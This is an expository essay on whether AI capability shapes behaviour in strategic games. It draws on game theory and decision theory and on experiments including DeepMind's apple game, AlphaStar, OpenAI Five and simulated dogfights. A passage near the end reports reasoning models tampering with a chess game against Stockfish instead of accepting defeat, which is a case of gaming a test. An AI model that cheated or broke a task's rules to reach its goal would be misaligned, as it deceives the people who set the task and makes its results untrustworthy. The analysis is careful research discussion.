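# Does Capability Determine How AI Systems Behave in Strategic Settings?

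## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

One claim about AI systems is that their capabilities shape, or even determine, how they act in strategic settings, where the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents do. For example, two agents might collect apples from the same small patch, each with a beam that can temporarily remove the other from the game. If only one can aim, it gains time alone with the apples by firing. The other would waste time on every shot, so it does better to keep picking, even though an apple is worth the same to both.

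In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, the AI laboratory, built a computer game of this kind. An apple earned one point and a hit earned nothing, so the only reason to attack was to pick apples undisturbed afterwards. The game clearly illustrates a modest form of the claim, but it does not show whether the same reasoning holds for a language model playing a government in a nuclear crisis, or whether ability matters more than the system's intended purpose.

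### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when given a task, and researchers measure it by the system's success at tasks. A disposition is what a system tends to do among the things it can do. People who test AI systems often call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses that term and draws the same distinction.

Philosophers use "disposition" more broadly. According to the rules of thumb in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), a disposition has a typical manifestation, needs a trigger, and supports a statement about what would happen if the trigger occurred. Fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck or dropped it. The paper argues that intelligence is itself a disposition. Used this broadly, the word no longer separates ability from tendency. The narrower sense keeps the two separate, but a disposition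 in that sense also needs a trigger, so a model that never attacks in a quiet scenario may still have a strong tendency to attack under threat.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In a standard model of test-taking, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the step from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A tendency can hurt in both directions, so for propensities they multiply two such curves:

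P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which it helps, and A scales the peak to 1. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very timid system that takes the certain $10 and a very reckless one that takes the 1% chance both choose badly, even if they can calculate the expected values correctly.

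A test score can therefore mix ability with tendency. In another of their examples, a system with excellent communication skills and little inclination to manipulate will probably do poorly at persuasion, and a tester who saw only the score might conclude that it lacked the skill. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues addressed this by writing questions so easy that ability would not limit the score. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated test procedure. It is stricter about tendency and does not infer intentions from outputs, because several incompatible accounts of a system's inner workings can fit the same outputs.

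An objective is what a system's choices promote, whether it comes from a numerical reward, training or an instruction. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In the apple game, it maps what the agent observes to a move. Behaviour is what the agent does when it follows its policy in a particular situation. Behaviour in one situation can be a poor guide to the policy. For example, an agent whose policy is to fire only when apples are scarce looks entirely peaceful where they are plentiful.

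### How ability enters a choice

An instrumental effect occurs when a change in ability changes which action best serves a fixed objective. Decision theory offers a compact way to write this. The best action is the one that maximises

Σ P(o | a, c, s) · U(o) − K(a, c), over all actions a in the feasible set A(c).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Here, c is the agent's capability and s is the situation, including the other agents. U(o) is the value of an outcome under the objective, and K is the value lost by taking the action, in the same units. Capability determines which actions are available (A), how likely each is to succeed (P) and how much is lost by taking each one (K). The objective determines U and how heavily lost time, ammunition or lives count in K.

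Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in the apple patch collects 10 apples if it doesn't attack. Attacking takes time in which it could have picked 2, and a hit lets it collect 8 more. If it hits with probability p, an attack brings 10 − 2 + 8p apples on average, which is more than 10 only when p is above one quarter. An agent that hits one time in ten expects 8.8 apples from attacking and should keep picking, while one that hits nine times in ten expects 15.2 and should attack. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 makes attacking more profitable but doesn't change the choice, so even a real instrumental effect may appear as a jump in behavior at a threshold, with long ranges of p on either side where behavior doesn't change.

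The other terms matter as much as accuracy. If apples are so plentiful that a hit brings only 1 extra apple, the attack isn't worthwhile at any accuracy. And if the objective counts both agents' apples equally, and the rival loses the 8 apples that the attacker gains from each hit, the attack lowers the total by 2 apples at any value of p, so even an agent that never misses would not fire.

The formula describes the best action, but a real system may not find it. Finding it takes ability, so capability also affects behaviour in this way. A weak planner may overlook an attack that would benefit it, or launch one that would not. Some systems may also follow habits from their training data that don't maximise anything. For those systems, the formula is at most a benchmark for judging their behaviour.

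### Games, equilibria and learning

In a strategic setting, the rival also makes choices, which may depend on what it expects the first agent to do. Game theorists classify these situations by how much the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two countries may dispute a border but both prefer to avoid a war.

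A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which temptation, or fear that others will defect, gives each player a reason to defect, although all do better by cooperating. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
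| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players have two motives for defecting, greed (4 rather than 3) and fear (1 rather than 0). In the stag hunt, another classic game, mutual cooperation yields 4 each and defecting against a cooperator yields only 3, so fear is the only motive for defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and even a player who knows the payoffs has to guess what the other will do.

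Tables like this one don't account for ability. In them, either player can cooperate or defect at will, and no cell covers a player who tries to defect and fails. Leibo and colleagues object that in real dilemmas, cooperating and defecting each take a long series of actions that agents must learn to carry out, and that one may be much harder to learn than the other.

Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent starts with roughly random moves, uses the results to estimate how much reward each move tends to bring in each situation, and comes to favour the moves with the higher estimates. In self-play, a system trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. This is very useful for producing strong players, but it makes the claim about capability harder to test because the opponent improves at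 the same time as the learner.

### Permits, shifts, determines

Someone who says that capability drives behaviour may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest version of the claim is that ability permits behaviour but does not guarantee it. Conduct that appears only in systems with the relevant ability would support this version. The same conduct in a system without that ability would count against it, or at least show that people had identified the wrong ability. The claim is close to a truism for successful acts, and it is weaker than it looks for attempts, because a system can attempt something it is unable to do. It is still useful in practice. If a laboratory shows that a model cannot carry out an attack, it knows the model will not succeed at one, but showing that the model can carry out the attack establishes very little about whether it will.

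A stronger claim is that ability shifts behaviour in a predictable direction. To test it, an experimenter writes down the expected direction, then changes ability while holding the objective, the situation and the other players fixed. If behaviour did not change, or changed with no pattern, that would count against the claim. The direction can differ between situations. In the DeepMind experiments, larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in a hunting game, and *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) concluded that greater capacity may bring either more or less cooperation. This counts against the simple claim that more capable systems are more aggressive. It is compatible with a theory that predicts the direction from the rewards and from how hard each strategy is to carry out, provided the prediction is made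 before the data are collected.

The strongest claim is that capability determines behaviour, so that anyone who knows how capable a system is can predict what it will do. One pair of equally capable systems that act differently in the same situation would refute this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues come close to providing such a pair. They shifted the tendencies of models from six families in either direction, for instance towards or away from risk, and measured both the shift and its effect on the tasks. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held out from it, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The questions were simple multiple-choice items, so the result is evidence against the general claim but only indirect evidence about games. An essay in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and foreign policy, describes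 a more direct case. In simulated crises, the models took ways out until the designers gave one side the explicit objective of settling a long dispute on its own terms, after which nuclear weapons were used.

The strongest claim is harder to dismiss if it is limited to cases where the objective and the situation are fixed. Capability might then determine behaviour, because a strong enough player would have only one good move. Whether this holds depends on the game, particularly on whether it has one equilibrium or several.

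Comparing two released models does little to test either of the stronger claims. If a developer's new model escalates less often in a war game than its old one, the difference could come from the size of the network, the training data, the default instructions or the safeguards, since developers usually change all of these between releases. A longer series of releases may not help. If developers add safeguards as their models become more capable, capability and restraint will rise together, and a graph of one against the other could hide an instrumental effect or create the appearance of one.

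Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Leibo and colleagues varied the number of units in the agents' networks without changing the rewards. This is about as close as the literature gets to isolating ability, though network size is only a proxy for it. Holding ability constant across different models is no easier. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that the usual benchmarks cover factual recall, reasoning and coding, and are poorly suited to military planning, where questions rarely have a single correct answer. Two models with equal scores may well differ in the ability that matters in a crisis.

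### Where the claim comes from

The claim comes partly from strategic studies, the academic field concerned with how states use and threaten force. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, and a colleague argued in 2016 that AI would disrupt existing balances of power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, Payne (2018) described how this could happen. Military AI makes a state's forces more lethal and lowers the risk to its own side, which changes what it stands to gain or lose by fighting. States that used to avoid war for fear of casualties might become willing to fight, while aggressors that used to get away with small attacks might now face intervention. Payne calls the net effect unclear.

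This is an instrumental effect, but a state makes the choice and the AI is one of its tools. An AI system that makes the choice itself is a separate case, and evidence that drones make governments bolder would not show that a more capable model behaves more boldly. Payne does discuss this second case, and his account depends heavily on the AI's objective. He writes that modern AI "faithfully seeks to maximise its exogenous reward function", and he thinks the main danger is that a machine may not solve a problem the way the humans who set the problem would have, given the same speed and precision.

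Payne also connected the two literatures early. *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (Payne, 2017) appeared within two weeks of DeepMind's announcement of the apple experiment and presented the experiment as relevant to war. Payne argued that groups of AI agents will face scarce resources, may come into conflict over them and will need to anticipate one another, but that their inclination to cooperate may differ radically from that of humans, whose sociability he traces to conflict between groups. The evidence at that stage was thin, and a review from NDU Press (2019) described his 2018 book on the subject as highly speculative. He has since run his own experiments, and *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports on language models in simulated nuclear crises.

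None of this makes Payne a determinist. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that scholars frown on technological determinism, which treats technology as the main or sole cause of change, and that it is common in military and think-tank writing. His 2018 article gives a historical counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union both acquired large nuclear arsenals, but the Americans built theirs around bombers and later gave submarines a larger role, while the Soviets concentrated on land-based missiles that could exploit the depth of the Eurasian landmass. The Soviets also made no discernible attempt to copy American strategists' game-theoretic doctrines. Payne attributes these differences to military culture and strategic circumstances.

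The claim's other source is alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Its central statement on how ability relates to goals is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) holds that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A system could excel at all three even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on one island.

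Bostrom notes that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a system that could rewrite itself and whose urgent goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is also about what is logically possible, and he does not suggest that it would be easy to give a powerful system a chosen goal. He argues that a system could plan flawlessly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths or be moved by them, so sufficient intelligence would not necessarily bring moral insight or the right goals.

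Orthogonality is a thesis about final goals, and an action depends on more than those, so ability can still influence behaviour. In the formula above, orthogonality means that c and U can take any combination of values. An instrumental effect is a change in the best action when c changes and U stays fixed, as when the agent learns to aim but still values only apples. Both can hold, just as a rectangle's height and width can vary freely while its area depends on both.

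Bostrom himself thinks that a very capable agent's behaviour can be predictable. If its designers succeed in giving it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and to do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. If it starts as a copy of a human mind, it may keep some human motives.

The orthogonality thesis threatens the claim that ability alone determines behaviour, because knowing a system's ability would not tell us its goal. The threat is less direct for the systems that companies actually build, because the thesis covers every agent that could exist. If a training method reliably produced similar goals in all strong systems, ability would be a fair guide to behaviour in practice. Without such a method, the claim can hold only where the same actions serve very different goals. Bostrom argues that this is often the case, at least for actions that secure means such as resources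 and survival, and he calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

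## How a new ability changes which actions are worth taking

In the apple patch, attacking was worthwhile only above a certain hit rate. That threshold is higher when a failed attack loses more. Suppose a successful attack gains 10, a failed one loses 30, and not attacking is worth 0. An agent that succeeds with probability p can expect 10p − 30(1 − p) from attacking. This is zero at p = 0.75, so attacking is worthwhile only above that rate. If practice raises the agent's success rate from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected value of attacking goes from −6 to +6, and the agent should switch from never attacking to always attacking.

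More generally, an attack that gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails breaks even at a success rate of L / (G + L). If a failed attack loses 100 instead of 30, the break-even rate rises to about 91%, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time should not attack.

| Success rate | Expected value if failure costs 30 | Expected value if failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −6 | −34 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −17.5 |
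| 0.90 | +6 | −1 |
| 0.95 | +8 | +4.5 |

A small gain in ability can again change behaviour abruptly. Suppose an agent loses 30 by failing. Someone who tested it at a 60% chance of success and again at 74% would have seen no attacks, and might wrongly expect none at 76%. Behaviour still depends on how the agent values a loss. If two agents both succeed 90% of the time, one that loses 30 by failing should attack, but one that loses 100 should not.

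The break-even rate depends on the value of waiting. If waiting is worth 4 rather than 0, the rate in the first case rises from 0.75 to 0.85. An agent also has to act on its own estimate of p. If waiting is worth 0, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time but puts its chances at 80% will attack and lose 2 on average. It would stop attacking if it judged its chances better, so better judgement can make an agent less aggressive even though greater skill can make it more aggressive. The success rate p also depends on the opponent, who may learn to defend.

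Games are a good place to test this because the objective is usually known and researchers can limit a system's abilities. If ability works this way, a tactic should appear once agents can carry it out and disappear when researchers remove the ability.

### StarCraft II with and without the limits

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player uses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. Players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. They call managing the economy and the overall plan "macro", and controlling individual units in a fight "micro".

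AlphaStar learned the game first by imitating human players and then by reinforcement learning in a league of agents that played one another. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that it had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5 games to 0 each, although TLO was not playing his usual race (*AlphaStar*, 2019). The agents in those matches saw the details of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. They averaged about 280 actions per minute against MaNa's 390, but their bursts were sometimes faster than either player's.

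Irpan (2019), who works in machine learning, wrote in a blog post about the matches that the agents could average up to 600 actions per minute over five seconds. Yet viewers saw bursts of 900 and even 1,500. The figures are compatible because the limit allows 50 actions in five seconds, and an agent that uses all 50 in the first two seconds acts at 1,500 per minute.

The January agents' most distinctive tactic relied on this kind of control. They built large numbers of Stalkers, an early Protoss unit that shoots from a distance and can jump in and out of a fight. Human players also use Stalkers, but a heavier unit, the Immortal, eventually counters them. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar wore down his Immortals with Stalkers and won. Irpan thought the tactic might be viable only with superhuman micro, and he proposed tightening the limits on bursts to see whether AlphaStar would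 have to learn something new.

DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than to click rate, reaction time or the view of the map. As evidence, it cited a version that had to use a camera and reached almost the same rating on an internal leaderboard. But MaNa beat a prototype of this version in an exhibition game. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), an article on the StarCraft site TL.net, reports that the prototype also massed Stalkers and that MaNa won through careful scouting and an army of Immortals. So the camera did not make this agent give up the tactic, even though the tactic failed. This is only one game, against an agent that had trained for seven days, and MaNa had already played five games against similar agents.

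The later agents played under tighter limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a cap of 22 actions in any five seconds and a camera that hid some information about enemy units outside its view. Moving the camera counted toward the cap, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019). AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

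Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, studied 90 replays of the later agents and found that the Protoss agent mostly harassed its opponents with Adepts and Oracles, two units that are good at raiding workers. Massed Stalkers no longer stood out. The threshold argument predicts this shift if Stalkers need fast bursts to beat their counters, but any of several other changes could also have altered the mix of units. The January agents trained for 14 days and played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. The later ones trained for 44 days against all three races, and part of their reward came from following strategies sampled from human games. Raids on workers also weren't new, since DeepMind had already described January agents that sacrificed two Oracles to disrupt an opponent's economy.

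Vinyals and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they trained agents under different action caps on one map, with Protoss on both sides. Lower caps made the agents significantly weaker. Higher caps also made them weaker, which surprised the researchers. A higher cap could not hurt an ideal player, who could leave the extra actions unused. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agents may have spent more effort refining their micro and less learning diverse strategies. If they are right, the extra speed changed what the agents practised as well as which of their tactics worked best. The test measured how well the agents played, not which units they chose, so it does not answer Irpan's question about Stalkers.

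The clearest individual case is in one of Liu's replays, where a human player sent Zerglings, small and fast attackers, against AlphaStar's workers. A human defender would sensibly have retreated, because the units overlap on the screen and each injured worker has to be found and pulled back within seconds. AlphaStar fought with its workers, pulled the injured ones back in time and lost none. Liu argues that AlphaStar would not choose some of its overly aggressive tactics without such precise control.

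That is the threshold argument applied to a real system, but Liu infers it from watching games. He proposes a proper test: train agents whose commands go wrong a fixed share of the time, such as 20%, and compare how they play. People also disagree about how large AlphaStar's remaining advantage was. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, said the later agents' control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. Liu counts about 124 effective actions per minute by the Protoss agent, excluding camera movements, against 78 by its human opponents.

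Other replays show that an agent may fail to take a clearly worthwhile action. When a human defended with Lurkers, which are invisible until the opponent builds a detector, AlphaStar's army went back and forth under fire for several minutes. AlphaStar could have built a detector but never did. Its skill in controlling units helped little because its training had not taught it when it needed a detector.

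### Speed, teamwork and constant attack in Dota 2

Two teams of five play Dota 2. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, which played all five heroes on its side, learned by self-play over ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of these.

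People who played against it noticed how much it attacked. In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, recounts that one player said he felt under pressure "at all times in the game". Scharre connects this style with the agents' speed, precision and coordination. They struck a target together and did just enough damage to destroy it.

Better coordination can make an attack worth attempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group attack works only if all five heroes act on time, and that each does so independently with probability 0.9. The attack then succeeds about 59% of the time. If each hero's reliability rises to 0.98, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If success gains 10 and failure loses 30, the average result changes from a loss of about 6 to a gain of about 6. OpenAI Five was well placed to reach this kind of reliability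 because five copies of the same neural network controlled the heroes and received almost the same information.

OpenAI Five's reactions mattered too, although its average advantage was small. Berner and colleagues give its average reaction time as 217 milliseconds and cite about 250 as typical for a human responding to something seen. Consistency probably made more of a difference. Irpan describes a match in which a human picked a hero who attacks by suddenly jumping in among his enemies. OpenAI Five disabled the hero every time he jumped into range, which no one would expect of a human team, and this ability made the plan useless. A team in little danger from ambushes can also safely advance more often, though nobody in these accounts varied reaction time to see whether it produced OpenAI Five's aggression.

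OpenAI Five became more selective about when to fight as it improved. Early in training, according to Berner and colleagues, it put large group fights ahead of gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it got ahead early, and otherwise often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later, it still relied on group fights when it had a significant advantage, but it avoided them and gathered resources when it was behind. The final version was also very good at judging when a badly injured hero should attack, a situation in which human players are often cautious.

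So greater skill made the aggression more selective. This is consistent with the complaints about constant pressure, because a team that attacks when it is ahead, and is nearly always ahead, will seem to its opponents to attack all the time. Scharre similarly concludes from several games that AI agents adjust how much they attack to the situation, and are not generally more aggressive or more cautious than people.

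The objective may explain part of the playing style. Besides winning, the reward included signals such as character deaths and resources collected. It also subtracted the opposing team's reward, so harming opponents counted as a gain. In the apple game, by contrast, a hit earned nothing in itself. Berner and colleagues warn that the playing style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the reward probably influenced it. Their description of the style summarises comments from human players and is not a count of attacks.

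One incident suggests that OpenAI Five did not reassess which actions were worth taking when its abilities changed. In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose the AI team's heroes, and the audience chose a poor combination. Scharre writes that the agents kept using their familiar tactics, which did not suit the new heroes, and played badly. Their policy came from months of training with better combinations. An instrumental effect that appears reliably over long training may therefore be missing when abilities change suddenly.

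### Head-on gun attacks in simulated dogfights

In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from several developers fought one another in a flight simulator. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human pilot in every round. It often fired while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other. Pilot training bans this shot because it risks a collision, and Scharre emphasises that nobody had programmed the agent to use it.

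Precise aim is one explanation. When two aircraft approach head-on, the target is in range for only a moment, and one fighter pilot called such shots "almost impossible" for humans. A pilot who will probably miss gains little from trying and still risks a crash, but the same shot is attractive to an agent that usually hits.

The consequences of a crash offer a different explanation. Nobody dies in a simulator, and if a collision counts only as a lost round, an agent that maximises its score has no reason to avoid one more than any other defeat. With the earlier numbers, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time should attack when the penalty for failure is 30. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, the break-even success rate is about 99%, and the same agent should turn away. The training ban reflects the higher penalty, because winning a practice fight isn't worth a pilot's life.

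The two explanations can both be true. Poor aim would have made the shot unattractive even in a simulator, and a large enough penalty for collisions could have made it unattractive even to someone with excellent aim. The human's defeat does not show which mattered more. He may have been unable to make the shot, or his training may have kept him from trying it.

DARPA and the US Air Force have since moved from simulators to real aircraft. In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. Because a collision would have been a disaster, the designers had good reason to penalise or prohibit manoeuvres that the simulator allowed. A useful experiment would be to train the same agent with several different penalties for collision and count the head-on attacks. If the attacks disappeared as the penalty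 rose while the agent's shooting accuracy stayed the same, the consequences of a collision would explain much of the original tactic.

### When the opponent learns too

The agents discussed so far mostly faced opponents whose abilities stayed the same during a match. When both sides learn, a skill can lose its value or make a previously worthless skill useful. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek, and found six successive phases of strategy. Each team's objective stayed the same, but each new phase pressured the other team to adapt.

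At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of movable boxes, and chasing no longer worked. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders began locking the ramps in place beforehand, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

Before the hiders learned to build shelters, a seeker that fetched a ramp would have wasted its time. Shelters made ramps useful, and the seekers needed no new physical ability to use them. Someone who knew everything about the seekers' abilities but nothing about the hiders' could not have predicted when the seekers would start using ramps. The sequence also depended on the designers putting ramps in the game, since without them the first shelters might have ended the contest.

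Agents in the AlphaStar league changed in a similar way. Early in the January training, many favoured fast, risky attacks, such as a rush with Photon Cannons, gun towers built next to the opponent's base. DeepMind reports that the agents later dropped these attacks for other strategies, including building a stronger economy. A failed rush leaves the attacker poorer, so it is a bad choice against opponents who know how to stop it. These agents took fewer early gambles as they became more capable, so greater skill does not always encourage attack.

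The defence they learned did not work against every cannon rush. In one of the replays that Liu studied, a human tried the tactic on the later AlphaStar with a slightly unusual layout, placing the cannon in a narrow space between two other buildings. AlphaStar sent its workers to destroy the cannon, but they became separated and failed, and AlphaStar lost the game. Training had made the cannon rush not worth using, but it became worthwhile again for a player who found a gap in the defence. An overall rating would not have revealed this gap, because AlphaStar was stronger than nearly every human player and still lacked the specific ability needed to stop this rush.

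### Actions outside the intended game

In each of these games, the agents chose among moves that the designers had intended to allow. A more capable system may also find ways to reach its goal that the designers did not intend. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had language models play chess against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the results. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of accepting defeat. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

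A system that cares only about winning has a reason to tamper here, because its chance of winning honestly is close to zero. Even a small chance of winning by tampering is better, unless breaking the rules counts as a loss. The calculation is the same as for the attack at the start, except that the alternative, playing honestly, is worth almost nothing. A model that put enough weight on fair play would accept defeat no matter how easily it could tamper.

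The difference between the two groups may be evidence that reasoning ability leads to cheating. A model that can think ahead is more likely to realise that it will lose and to think of another way to win. The other models' response to the hint partly supports this explanation. Once they had the information they might have failed to work out, they tried to cheat too, so a complete inability to try cannot explain why they had kept to the rules.

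But the hint may also have sounded like permission to look for a workaround. The two groups of models were also trained differently, and rewarding a model for reaching a result could make it more likely to pursue one by any available means. A better comparison would give one model the same instructions each time and vary how long it may reason. The choice of opponent matters too. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* describes the design as one in which honest play does not lead to success, so the results are weak evidence of what the same models would do in a game they could win honestly.

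## How learning capacity changes whether agents fight or cooperate

An agent can be unable to learn an attack that would benefit it. Agents that learn by trial and error must build every strategy from single moves, such as a step, a turn or a shot. If an agent's neural network is too small to learn to aim, it will never discover how much reward accurate shooting brings. Leibo and colleagues tested whether this matters by changing the size of the network but not the rewards in two games: the apple game, which they call Gathering, and a hunting game called Wolfpack.

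### Two games and one kind of learner

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. An agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each step it can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, use its beam or stand still.

In Gathering, an apple grows back some time after an agent picks it, and an agent hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a fixed period. Leibo and colleagues could make apples scarcer by slowing their regrowth, and could make losing a fight more consequential by lengthening the absence. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired relative to the time both agents were in the game.

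In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase a third player (the prey). When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The higher reward represents the advantage of guarding the carcass together, since a lone wolf may lose it to scavengers. Hunting alone counts as defection, measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so 0 means they always hunted together and 1 means they always hunted alone. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways, either by meeting first and then hunting together or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other.

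Each agent's reward estimates came from a neural network called a deep Q-network. After every action, the learner corrects its estimate Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is what the agent sees, a is its action, r is the reward it receives and s′ is what it sees next. The maximum is over its possible next actions a′. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent values a move at 2, receives 1 for an apple and values its best next move at 3. With γ = 0.99, the reward plus the discounted value of the next move is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to about 2.2. Through these updates, a shot that earns nothing itself can gradually gain a high value, because the agent tends to pick apples undisturbed afterwards.

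The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each. If every input connects to every unit in the first layer, the network has about 34,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At the end of training, the agents still chose one action in ten at random. In Gathering, they trained for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 full games.

### Turning long games into a payoff matrix

Neither game has a single action for cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues had to work out whether the games were social dilemmas. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful or absences short, which produced peaceful policies, and others where apples were scarce and absences long, which produced aggressive ones. They then matched the policies against each other in every combination and averaged the rewards. This gave a two-by-two table in which each player's only choice is which policy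 to use for the whole game. They did the same for Wolfpack, using policies trained under high and low rewards for hunting together.

Such a table has four possible payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

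The game of Chicken, one of their standard examples, shows how the test works.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this Chicken game, R = 3, P = 0, T = 4 and S = 1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 0) and being exploited (3 > 1). It also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, since 2 × 3 is more than 4 + 1. Greed is present because T > R (4 > 3), but fear is absent because P < S (0 < 1). The game is therefore a social dilemma in which greed is the only motive for defecting.

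Most of the dilemmas Gathering produced were prisoner's dilemmas, in which agents have two motives to defect, greed and fear. The fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with games of Chicken and stag hunts, so someone who looked only at the payoff tables could mistake Gathering and Wolfpack for the same game.

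### Opposite effects of a larger network

Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes and found that the larger one made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Plots in their DeepMind post about the work show that the difference in Gathering held at every level of scarcity.

Their explanation is that capacity helps an agent learn whichever strategy is harder to carry out. An agent can pick apples peacefully with little regard for what its rival does, but to shoot, it must track a moving target and line up with it. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone without paying attention to its partner, but to hunt together it must adjust to its partner's position. Leibo and colleagues give everyday examples of the same contrast, noting that it takes coordination both to stand aside so that someone can pass through a narrow corridor and to block a rival's way.

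This account applies only when the harder strategy earns more reward, and shooting doesn't when apples are plentiful. It also implies that once a network is big enough to learn both strategies well, adding units shouldn't make it more likely to choose the harder one. A comparison of two small networks may have covered just the range of sizes over which aiming becomes learnable. If so, it would be a mistake to expect ever larger networks to keep getting more aggressive in Gathering.

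Leibo and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing the result, and they did not measure the difficulty of each strategy separately. One other possibility is that larger networks pick apples faster, which would leave fewer for the rival. A useful test would be to give small networks a beam that aims itself. If the difficulty of aiming fully explains the result, these agents should attack about as often as large networks do.

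The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of learning from that of the success rates discussed in the previous section. An agent with a larger network may shoot more because it learned to shoot at all, or because it learned to shoot more accurately and so found shooting more rewarding. Either would raise the agent's estimate of the value of shooting.

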